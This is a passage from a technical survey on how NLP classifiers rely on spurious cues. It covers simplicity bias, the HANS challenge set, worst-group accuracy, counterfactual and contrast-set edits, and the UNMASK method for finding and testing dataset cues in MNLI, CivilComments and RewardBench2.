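Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of feature as a choice between ways of compressing the labels. The idea extends the description lengths that Lovering and colleagues measured by splitting the cost in two, one part for describing the model and one for correcting its errors. The total cost for N examples is

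L + N · c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and c is the average number of bits it needs per label. A model that uses a simple cue has a low L but a higher c if the cue is sometimes wrong. A model that uses a complex, reliable feature has a high L and a low c.

The cheaper model therefore depends on the amount of data. The costs of the two models are equal at

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (c_simple − c_complex).

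Suppose the simple model takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.5 bits per label, and the complex one takes 1,000 bits plus 0.2 bits per label. Then N* = 900/0.3 = 3,000. The cue gives the shorter description when there are fewer than 3,000 examples, and the complex feature does when there are more. A less reliable cue needs more bits per label, so N* is smaller.

The formula also covers underspecified data, where both features predict the label perfectly. In that case, c is the same for both models and the denominator is zero. A learner would then choose the simple model for any N, as long as the added data is of the same kind.

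Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was below or above 5. The digit's shape indicated the answer, and so did its colour, a simple but less reliable cue. For each feature, they trained a network on data in which only that feature was useful, and estimated L from how quickly the network learned. They then predicted how much data it would take for a network trained on all the features to switch from relying on colour to relying on shape.

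In a second version, the images also carried small watermarks that predicted the label very well, but only for a learner that had memorised many patterns. With enough data, networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks. More data can therefore increase reliance on a spurious feature if that feature is complex and highly predictive. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

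This is strong evidence that the speed at which a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it uses when both are present. It is weaker evidence that simplicity is the cause, because Marty and colleagues define a simple model as one that the network learns quickly.

Paren's results show another limit of the compression account, which describes a learner that always finds the model compressing the data best. Training can stop before a network finds that model. With a fixed number of training steps, Paren's transformer learned an 18-bit parity function best from 8,000 examples. With 80,000 examples, it was right on only 51 percent of its training data, so it had learned almost nothing. When the number of steps grew with the data, larger datasets let the transformer learn longer functions, as the compression account would predict.

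### From toy features to text

In all these accounts, predictivity alone does not determine which feature a network uses, and features that are easier to learn have an advantage. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes complex features easier to learn, because the model has already learned part of what it needs to compute them. This would explain why RoBERTa models with more pre-training needed fewer counterexamples to switch to linguistic features.

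These measures differ in what makes a feature easy. For Hermann and colleagues, one feature can be easier because it contributes more to the input, even if both are equally simple to compute. In the parity experiments, ease depends on the number of positions involved. The compression measure can probably account for both, since each affects how fast a network learns, but it requires training a network first. None of these measures would let a researcher predict how easy a feature is from a description such as "contains hedging".

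Toy features also lack some properties of features in text. The parity functions use separate positions, so an experimenter can change one feature without affecting the other. Mood and confidence share words and sentence patterns, and which of them the model followed depended on which way they coincided. A theory that gives each feature one fixed availability cannot explain this result. Some features of text, such as whether a statement is a lie, also require knowledge that is not in the text to recognize, and may be hard for a model for this reason alone.

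Real training data usually contain many partly predictive features. Marty and colleagues expect that a learner may blend several of them instead of switching from one to another. The feature-strength study included a small test with six coinciding features, using an earlier list of 21. In that test, fine-tuning and probing no longer fully agreed, so ratings from pairs may not predict what a classifier learns when more than two features compete.

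## Challenge sets: texts on which the cue and the label disagree

Researchers often want to test a classifier that someone has already trained on ordinary data. Unlike in controlled training, they cannot change how often a cue failed in the training data, but they can choose the test texts. A challenge set contains many s-only texts, which are rare in most ordinary test sets. The method requires only the classifier's answers, so it works for both word-counting models and commercial chatbots.

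### Three heuristics and thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues published the challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) in 2019. They suspected that models trained on MNLI use three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before.

- The lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. It fails for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor".
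- The subsequence heuristic predicts entailment if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. It fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic predicts entailment if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

These rules usually give the correct label in the MNLI training data. About 90 percent of the pairs with full word overlap are entailments, as are about 95 percent of the pairs that fit each of the two narrower rules.

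For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. One template of the second kind has the premise "The (noun 1) (preposition) the (noun 2) (verb)" and the hypothesis "The (noun 2) (verb)". A program filled each template 1,000 times, producing 30,000 pairs. All the pairs have full word overlap, so half are "both" texts and half are s-only.

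Two precautions kept out other sources of difficulty. The nouns and verbs make sense in any combination, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it describes something odd, like a book reading a student. In templates that depend on how a particular verb behaves, the verb had to appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the MNLI training data.

### BERT's scores on HANS

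McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older models on MNLI. BERT classified 84 percent of the MNLI test set correctly, but on HANS its accuracy depended almost entirely on the label.

| Heuristic | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The older models scored between 1 and 11 percent on the non-entailment pairs, so they were not guessing. A model that picked one of the three NLI labels at random would get two thirds of these pairs right, because both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as non-entailment. BERT's average over all six cells is 55 percent, which looks like guessing and hides this pattern, so HANS scores are much more informative when researchers report entailment and non-entailment separately.

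The pairs are harder than MNLI for people too, but people make a different kind of error. Paid online workers got 76 percent right, with nearly the same accuracy on entailment and non-entailment pairs. Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100 percent. The improvement partly carried over to a separate set of comparisons with full word overlap. Accuracy on non-entailments rose from 28 to 73 percent for short comparisons, but only from 26 to 33 percent for longer ones.

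The added pairs could also introduce a new cue. In one experiment, every added pair with a passive premise was an example of non-entailment. Before the additions, BERT had correctly classified all the HANS pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis. Afterwards it misclassified all of them, probably because it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

### Worst-group accuracy

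HANS was built around one family of cues. If a dataset has several suspected cues, researchers often divide an ordinary test set into groups by cue and label, compute the accuracy in each group g, and report the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of (correct answers in g) / (texts in g).

The CivilComments dataset of online comments is a common example. In the version that Ravuru and Srivastava used, annotators marked which of eight identities each comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Combining each identity with the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" gives 16 groups. BERT classified 92.6 percent of all comments correctly, but only 59.0 percent of those in its worst group.

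Low worst-group accuracy does not always mean a high s-only error. BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians. A classifier that treated any mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity would do well on this group and badly on harmless comments that mention Christians. BERT may have learned that comments about Christians are less often toxic than comments about other groups, or it may miss toxic comments in general. Its accuracy on toxic comments that mention no identity would help distinguish these explanations.

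Worst-group accuracy also depends on the smallest groups. Ravuru and Srivastava divided an MNLI test set into six groups by label and by the presence of a negation word. BERT did worst on neutral pairs with a negation, with an accuracy of 62 percent, but that group had only 87 examples, so the uncertainty is about 10 percentage points in either direction. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low, so worst-group accuracy looks worse when there are many small groups.

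### Baselines from August 2026

Ravuru and Srivastava's results from August 2026 include BERT and RoBERTa models trained in the standard way, before any attempt to reduce their reliance on cues. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, all pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| HANS non-entailments: lexical overlap | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| HANS non-entailments: subsequence | 1.4% | 30.2% |
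| HANS non-entailments: constituent | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 59.0% | 55.7% |

RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, is much better on HANS but slightly worse on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pre-training makes models rely less on word overlap but does not help them separate identity from toxicity. The claim about word overlap is well supported, but the claim about identity needs more evidence than worst-group accuracy, which can fall for reasons unrelated to identity. Either way, a model's ranking on one challenge set does not reliably predict its ranking on another.

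The result of a single training run can also be misleading. Across the three runs, the standard deviation of BERT's accuracy was 0.2 points on ordinary MNLI pairs but 9.8 points on the lexical overlap non-entailments, where it was larger than the average score. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had already reported such variability among BERT models with similar MNLI scores. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned BERT ten times, with three passes through the data each time, and it predicted entailment for an average of 94.7 percent of HANS. The length of training matters too, as they note that more than ten passes significantly improve the HANS score.

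### Prompted models

Large language models that are prompted rather than fine-tuned on MNLI have had less opportunity to learn its particular regularities. They do better on HANS than BERT does, but worse than they do on MNLI. In June 2025, Min and colleagues reported that GPT-4o scored 82 percent on HANS, both without examples and with five, and 91 and 89 percent respectively on MNLI. The prompt allowed only the answers "Yes" and "No", so these MNLI scores are probably easier to reach than scores on the usual three labels. *C2PO* (December 2025), which proposes a method for reducing the use of cues, reports 65.1 percent on HANS and 80.1 percent on MNLI for the older GPT-4.

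Neither result is split by label, but half of the HANS pairs are non-entailments, so a minimum accuracy on those pairs can be calculated from the overall score. Assuming no errors on entailments, the minimum is 64 percent for GPT-4o and about 30 percent for GPT-4. Their actual accuracy on non-entailments could be much higher if they also made errors on entailments.

A model's HANS score can also rise without the model getting better at NLI. When Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87 percent on HANS but fell to 75 percent on MNLI. GPT-4o answered "No" more often on both datasets, which Min and colleagues attribute to the diagrams exaggerating small differences in wording. The method in *C2PO* reached 99.6 percent on HANS with a DeepSeek model, but only 65.9 percent on MNLI.

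Newer challenge sets use other cues. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models interpret a sentence by its structure or by what usually happens. In its title, the cat chased the dog, although one would expect the reverse. The median gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences was 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. The table shows Gemini's accuracy on the easiest questions, with and without a "thinking" mode that has it reason at length before answering.

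| Complexity of the sentence | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, thinking | Implausible, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 98.3% | 80.0% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 66.7% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 54.2% | 87.1% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 70.2% | 37.3% | 91.0% | 74.7% |

Gemini did no better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones when the sentences were simplest, so implausible content was not a problem in itself. A gap appeared as the sentences became more complex, which suggests that Gemini relied on plausibility mainly when it failed to parse their structure. Thinking narrowed the gap on these questions. On questions of medium difficulty, thinking widened it, from 8 to 33 points at the highest complexity. An earlier test suite, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), found that giving models a few examples was not enough to prevent shortcuts and suggested step-by-step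 reasoning as a possible remedy, which the Gemini results support only in part.

The reverse test is to delete words that the task should require. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) removed all nouns from MNLI pairs and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72 percent, compared with 56 percent for GPT-4o, 49 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 43 for Grok 4.7 and 36 for Mistral Large 3. This fits the idea that fine-tuning on MNLI teaches a model cues in the remaining words. But on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, RoBERTa kept only 19 percent and GPT-4o kept 48, so the pattern does not hold across datasets. Some pairs may also still contain enough information to answer without spurious cues.

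### Reliance on the cue or ignorance of something else

Researchers often take a low HANS score as direct evidence that a model uses the heuristics. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, uses HANS this way to measure a blind spot in a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. Joshi and colleagues object that the score also depends on whatever else is new in the test pairs. Word overlap affects the label only in combination with other features, so a test writer who wants a non-entailment with full overlap has to change something else in the sentences, and a model may fail because it does not understand that change.

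They compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's own development set in which more than 80 percent of the hypothesis words occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI high-overlap, entailment | MNLI high-overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large scores 93.6 percent on the MNLI non-entailments, so it cannot simply be predicting entailment for every pair with high overlap. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference between its MNLI and HANS results to constructions in HANS that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "probably".

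If the non-entailments in the MNLI subset resemble those in the training data, a model can recognise many of them by a negation that appears only in the premise. The 93.6 percent would then overstate how well the model handles overlap. The subset also includes pairs in which one hypothesis word is missing from the premise, and that word may reveal the label. HANS probably exaggerates how much reliance on overlap matters in ordinary data, and the MNLI subset probably understates it.

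Unfamiliar grammar also cannot explain all of BERT's errors. In one HANS template, the hypothesis only swaps the two nouns of a plain active sentence, and BERT got none of these pairs right in McCoy and colleagues' test. Yet Lovering and colleagues noted that BERT's representations contain information about who did what to whom.

Both explanations can also be true of the same error. A model that cannot interpret a passive sentence still has to output a label, and BERT's was nearly always entailment. The failure to interpret the passive may explain why BERT missed the right label, while word overlap may explain why it output entailment instead. Gemini behaved similarly on complex implausible sentences.

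### Controls that would separate the two

HANS includes some constructions with both labels, which provides a control. BERT labelled every passive pair as entailment, so it was right on all the pairs that are entailments and wrong on all the others. This rules out random errors on passives, but not the possibility that BERT answers "entailment" by default.

Testing for such a default requires "neither" texts, which HANS lacks. For the premise "The senators were helped by the managers", the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers" is s-only. The hypothesis "The lawmakers assisted the supervisors" is a "neither" text, because it requires the same understanding of the passive but shares almost no words with the premise. A model that gets only the first wrong is relying on overlap, while one that gets both wrong may not understand passives. The second hypothesis also requires knowing synonyms,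 so the test should check for that by including its entailed counterpart, "The supervisors assisted the lawmakers".

Another control is to teach the construction without contradicting the cue. McCoy and colleagues' additional training pairs made the constructions familiar but also included cases where word overlap fails as a cue. A cleaner experiment would add passives with low overlap and both labels. If errors on the s-only passives then disappeared, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.

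Test writers can also keep their texts close to the original data. *MERGE* (2025) creates variants of existing NLI pairs by replacing single expressions, to avoid adding other difficulties. It counts an original pair as solved only if the model is right on at least a set share of its variants. Both fine-tuned and prompted models generalised poorly even to these small changes, so unfamiliar constructions are not the only reason that NLI models fail outside their usual test sets. But the replacements do not target a particular cue, so these failures do not show what the models relied on.

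The most direct control is to give the model the same text with and without the misleading cue. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with synthetic patient histories in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses, and some training histories included an early suggestion that was right 70 percent of the time. On test histories without a suggestion, the model was right in 65.8 percent of cases. When the same histories included a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell to 37.0 percent. The medical evidence was identical, so its difficulty cannot explain the drop. The model also got about a third of the cases wrong without any suggestion, and a researcher who tested it only on misleading suggestions would have attributed those errors to the cue.

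## Counterfactual tests: editing a text and watching the prediction

A counterfactual test leaves most of the text unchanged and compares the predictions before and after the edit, which avoids many of the differences between a challenge set and ordinary data. A changed prediction is weaker evidence that the classifier uses the edited feature if the edit also changed other properties that could affect the prediction.

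### Cue edits and label edits

A cue edit changes the spurious feature s and keeps the correct label, so the prediction should stay the same. In the review "Spielberg's new film is dull", replacing "Spielberg" with "Kurosawa" is a cue edit. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" is a label edit, which changes the target feature t and leaves s in place, so the prediction should change.

Whether an edit should change the prediction depends on the task. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should change the prediction of a sentiment classifier, but not that of a model that predicts how helpful a review is.

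A classifier can pass one test and fail the other, as the table shows for four simple rules.

| Rule | After a cue edit, the prediction | After a label edit, the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | stays (right) | stays (wrong) |
| Follow s | changes (wrong) | stays (wrong) |
| Follow t | stays (right) | changes (right) |
| t and s together | changes if the text has t (wrong) | changes only if the text has s |

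A classifier might label a review positive only when the review is favourable and mentions Spielberg. It would pass a test that adds or removes the mention in unfavourable reviews, because its prediction would stay negative. It would also pass a test that changes whether a review mentioning him is favourable, because its prediction would change too. A researcher could catch the error by removing the mention from favourable reviews, which would wrongly change the prediction to negative.

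### Reviews and sentence pairs edited by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB film reviews while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One edit changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. In other edits, workers inserted a sarcastic aside or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic.

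A text rarely has a single smallest edit. Two workers edited each review, and only about a quarter of the positions that either worker changed were changed by both. For reviews of up to 50 tokens, the share was 42 percent.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on the original reviews, the revised ones, or both. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM) that assigns a weight to each word.

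| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM trained on originals did no better than chance on the revised reviews. It had given large weights to words such as "romantic" (positive) and "horror" (negative), which the workers usually did not change. In the combined data, these words occur in both versions of a review and so with both labels. BERT lost only about 5 points, perhaps because its pre-training included text in which such patterns do not hold.

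BERT's 95.1 percent is harder to interpret because some of the gain may come from learning how the workers edit. A separate BERT model could tell revised reviews from originals 77 percent of the time. Testing on text from other sources avoids this problem. With equal amounts of training data, BERT trained on the combined set beat BERT trained on originals alone by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. Joshi and He found that the benefit depends on what the editors change, which is partly why Ravuru and Srivastava kept edited texts out of their own training data.

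For NLI, the workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs, once for each of the two other labels. Revised premises are a strict test for a classifier that ignores the premise, because its prediction stays the same when the label changes. If it was right about the original pair, it gets both revisions wrong. If it was wrong, it gets one of the two right. A classifier of this kind with 69 percent accuracy on the originals should therefore score (1 − 0.69)/2, or 15.5 percent, on the revisions. Kaushik and colleagues' hypothesis-only network scored 69.0 percent on the originals and 15.4 percent on the revisions.

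BERT, trained on all of SNLI, classified 90.4 percent of the original pairs correctly but only 54.3 percent of the pairs with revised premises. Each hypothesis in the revised pairs appears with two different labels, so a classifier that ignored the premise could get at most 50 percent of them right. BERT must therefore have used the premise at least some of the time.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed label edits as a standard part of a test set. They define a contrast set for a text x as a sample from

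{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where d measures how different two texts are, ε is a small number, and y′ is the correct label of x′. Usually y′ differs from the label of x. In practice there is no formula for d, and experts judge which edits are small. A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every text right, including the original.

The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well and in most cases had created them. They worked without looking at any model's predictions, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses. This distinguishes contrast sets from adversarial examples, which are cue edits chosen because they make a particular model change its answer when the correct answer stays the same. Most edits took one to three minutes.

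The table shows four of the ten datasets. The task in PERSPECTRUM is to decide whether an argument supports or opposes a claim, and the task in the last row is to attach a prepositional phrase to a verb or a noun.

| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited texts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
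| Prepositional phrases | parser | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

People classified the edited IMDB reviews about as accurately as the originals, scoring 93.9 and 94.3 percent. BERT's error rate was 6.2 percent on the originals and 15.8 percent on the edited reviews. These rates add up to 22 percent, which is also the share of pairs with at least one error, so BERT was hardly ever wrong on both versions. In nearly all the failed pairs, it gave the same answer before and after the edit. This could happen because the classifier relied on something the editor left in place, or because it did not understand the new wording.

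Some evidence suggests that the parser decided mostly from the words before the phrase, for example by treating "with" as closer to "demanded" than to "talks" whatever came next. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues found that many of the verb–preposition combinations in this contrast set are at least fairly strongly associated with one answer in the training data. They suggest that this could explain the low consistency.

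A contrast set can reveal a classifier's errors on slightly edited versions of a text, but it cannot establish that there are none, because editors try only a few of the possible changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power" and that challenge sets have the same limitation.

### Automatic edits with antonyms

Kaushik and colleagues' edits and checks cost $10,778. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tried to automate label edits. They trained a word-counting classifier and selected the words with the largest weights. For each word, their program looked for two training texts with opposite labels that were nearly identical apart from one such word, for example "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". If it found a close enough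 match, it treated the word as determining the label. It then replaced all such words in the training texts with antonyms from a dictionary and reversed the labels.

On IMDB, the program selected 32 words, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them. Adding the edited texts to the training data raised accuracy on hand-edited long reviews from 61.5 to 74.4 percent, but lowered it on ordinary long reviews from 81.6 to 74.2 percent. With 282 words chosen by people, accuracy was 85.7 percent on the hand-edited reviews and 77.3 percent on the ordinary ones. The same classifier did only slightly better on the hand-edited reviews, at 86.9 percent, when its training data included hand-edited reviews, but this did not lower its accuracy on ordinary ones.

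The weights changed in the desired direction. In Kindle reviews, "free" correlates with negative labels because people often complain about free books. The program made a positive example from "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" by replacing "boring" with "interesting" and keeping "free", and the weight of "free" moved from −1.41 to −0.92. But the program doesn't check whether the new label is correct. If its list contained "dull" but not "tedious", it could turn "dull and tedious" into "lively and tedious" and label the result positive.

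### When edits remove an association

Edited texts can carry the same associations as the originals, or new ones. The earlier formula for edits that leave a word in place is a special case of a result in *Competency Problems* that also covers words the edit adds. Suppose biased collection has left a share p of the texts with a certain word with the label 1. Among the edited texts that contain the word, let e be the share to which the edit added it, and let c be the chance that the edit changed the label. Gardner and colleagues call c the edit sensitivity. Rearranged, their result is

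P(y′ = 1 | word in edited text) − 1/2 = (p − 1/2)(1 − e)(1 − 2c).

The factor 1 − e appears because the texts that gained the word dilute the bias. They come from texts without the word, which under the model's assumptions have each label half the time. The factor 1 − 2c appears because each changed label subtracts a text from one label's count and adds it to the other's.

The product is zero if the original data had no bias, if every occurrence of the word is new (e = 1), or if the edit changes the label half the time (c = 1/2). Editors can't control the original bias. To get e = 1, they would have to remove every word that was present and add every word that was absent, which makes no sense for language. Their only remaining option is to make edits that change the label half the time.

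Kaushik and colleagues' edits always reversed the label, so c = 1. Suppose a word occurs with the positive label 80 percent of the time and the editors neither add nor remove it. In the revisions, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.3, or 20 percent, so the word predicts the negative label as well as it predicted the positive one in the originals. This is consistent with the results of the SVM trained only on revisions, which scored 91.2 percent on revised reviews and 58.3 percent on originals. In the combined data, 80 and 20 percent average to 50. Reversing every label therefore removes the correlation for words that stay in place, as long as the originals remain in the dataset. To remove it in the edited texts alone, c must be 1/2.

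Gardner and colleagues concede that no human editor could meet the independence assumptions behind this result, so they treat it as a guideline and recommend measuring c for each word during editing.

### The sensitivity of boolean functions

The quantity c resembles sensitivity, a measure of complexity for boolean functions, which map strings of zeros and ones to 0 or 1. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of positions in x where flipping the digit changes the value of f. The sensitivity of f is its largest sensitivity at any string. It is 1 for a function that depends on a single position and 10 for a parity function of ten positions.

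Randomly collected data contain almost no information about sensitivity. Two random strings of length d are neighbours with probability d/2^d, so among 1,000 strings of length 40 the chance of finding a pair of neighbours is about 1 in 55,000. A learner can therefore fit such a sample with a function of low sensitivity, and Gardner and colleagues expect learners biased towards simple functions to do so. If the true rule is highly sensitive, as they think it is for language, these learners will learn the wrong function.

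Label edits add the missing neighbouring texts. Each edit that changes the label shows one position where the true function is sensitive, so the number of such edits around a text is a lower bound on the function's sensitivity at that text. The analogy is loose because changing one word of a sentence often produces nonsense, and because no one has defined sensitivity for a dataset, only for a function.

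### UNMASK step by step

Cue edits require knowing which cues to test. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava presented in August 2026, finds candidate cues automatically and tests whether a trained classifier relies on them.

UNMASK starts by showing GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels and asking for surface patterns that are not needed for the task. Each pattern must come with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text, which makes it a feature in the sense of Lovering and colleagues. UNMASK therefore cannot find cues such as topic and style, which no short expression can detect. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the code with its description and sends faulty code back for repair. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MNLI pairs, and 172 remained after repairs and the removal of duplicates.

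The next step uses 70 percent of the pairs to test each pattern for an association with each label. It measures the association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label among texts with the pattern divided by the odds among texts without it. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test that adjusts for the 516 combinations of pattern and label. It must then pass again on the remaining 30 percent of the pairs. UNMASK keeps the ten passing patterns with the best combined score for odds ratio, frequency and reliability.

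The next step is to screen the classifier's errors for signs that it relies on the cue. The screen tests whether, on texts that contain the cue but for which the associated label is wrong, the classifier predicts that label more often than it does without the cue. This is close to comparing the s-only error with the neither error. All ten cues passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa.

The last step is the counterfactual test, in which GPT-4o edits out the cue. The Python code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted edit, UNMASK computes

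Δp = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text).

A negative value means removing the cue made the classifier less likely to predict the label. UNMASK counts the classifier as relying on the cue if the average is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01.

Suppose editing three texts changes the probability by −0.15, −0.10 and 0. The average change is −0.083, well beyond the threshold. But three texts are too few to rule out chance, since the t-statistic is −1.9 and the p-value is about 0.2. With 60 texts in the same proportions, the average would be the same and the t-statistic would be about −10.

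### Ten cues in MNLI

The table gives the average change in BERT's probability for the associated label, in percentage points, and UNMASK's conclusion about which models rely on the cue.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change for BERT | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Over half the words shared | entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
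| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
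| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "All", "always" or "every" in premise, "no", "never" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The odds ratio does not predict the size of the effect. The three word-overlap cues have some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest effects. They are far more common than most of the other cues, which may be why BERT learned them so well.

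Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a cue can have a very high odds ratio without the model using it. The BERT result is weak evidence for this. The average change of −7.4 points is larger than for two cues that passed the test, and this cue failed only because there were just 27 edited pairs, which give a rough 95 percent interval of −17 to +2 points. They calculate that the test had only a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of the observed size but still think it more likely that BERT does not rely on the cue, though it would be fairer to call the result undecided. RoBERTa's near-zero result for "there" or "is" with "no" or "none", from 78 edited pairs, is better evidence.

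### What else an edit changes

GPT-4o removed all the listed cues in a text together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each Δp as an upper bound on a single cue's contribution. For example, every pair with the last cue in the table also has a negation in the hypothesis.

An edit can also remove too little. One hypothesis about temples in Nepal contained "neither", "nor" and "no one", and the accepted edit uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. Although GPT-4o was instructed not to replace listed words with synonyms, the edit counts as free of negation because the list of negation words includes "can't" and "not" but lacks "cannot". A model that responds to negation in general would respond to both versions, so in such cases Δp understates its reliance on negation.

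Rewriting a text may also cause unintended changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes ideal counterfactual texts as intractable to produce and uses language-model rewrites as approximations. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied the errors that unintended changes cause in tests of reward models, which score chatbot answers. For instance, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever it has been asked to change.

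Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for positive sentiment and 2 for correct spelling, so a negative answer with typing errors scores 0. A positive rewrite that also corrects the errors scores 3, so comparing it with the original would give 3 points as the effect of sentiment. When that rewrite is turned back to negative, its spelling stays correct and it scores 2, so the difference between the rewrites is the correct 1 point. The method is exact if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score adds to that of the intended change.

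UNMASK compares each original with a single rewrite, so Δp includes the effect of GPT-4o's writing style. The originals also come from BERT's training data, and each has the label that goes with the cue. A model is usually more confident about the right answer for a text it was trained on than for a new one, so the probability BERT gives that label could fall by a few points after any rewrite. This matters most for BERT's smaller effects, of 7 or 8 points. RoBERTa's near-zero result shows that rewriting does not always lower the probability, but UNMASK has no matching control for BERT. Rewriting the edited texts again to restore the cue would provide one.

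The labels are a smaller concern. The audit of 100 accepted edits found six failures, five of them in NLI pairs. The errors in those five were mostly subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely".

### Toxic comments and preferred answers

On CivilComments, UNMASK again selected ten cues, and both models relied on all of them. Six contain names of religious, ethnic or sexual groups, and UNMASK found these without using the dataset's identity labels. Removing the cues lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. When GPT-4o removed one cue at a time and kept the others, every cue except interjections still had a clear effect on BERT.

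Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery and statistical steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark in which each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the safety subset, apologetic words such as "sorry" were associated with preferred answers (odds ratio 25.5). In the Focus subset, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected (6.4), and in mathematics, an opening that promises to solve the problem "step by step" was associated with preferred answers (22.7). One of the six subsets had no significant cue among 95 candidates. They did not test a reward model, so these results show only associations in the data. Some of the associations may also be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a request for someone's personal information.

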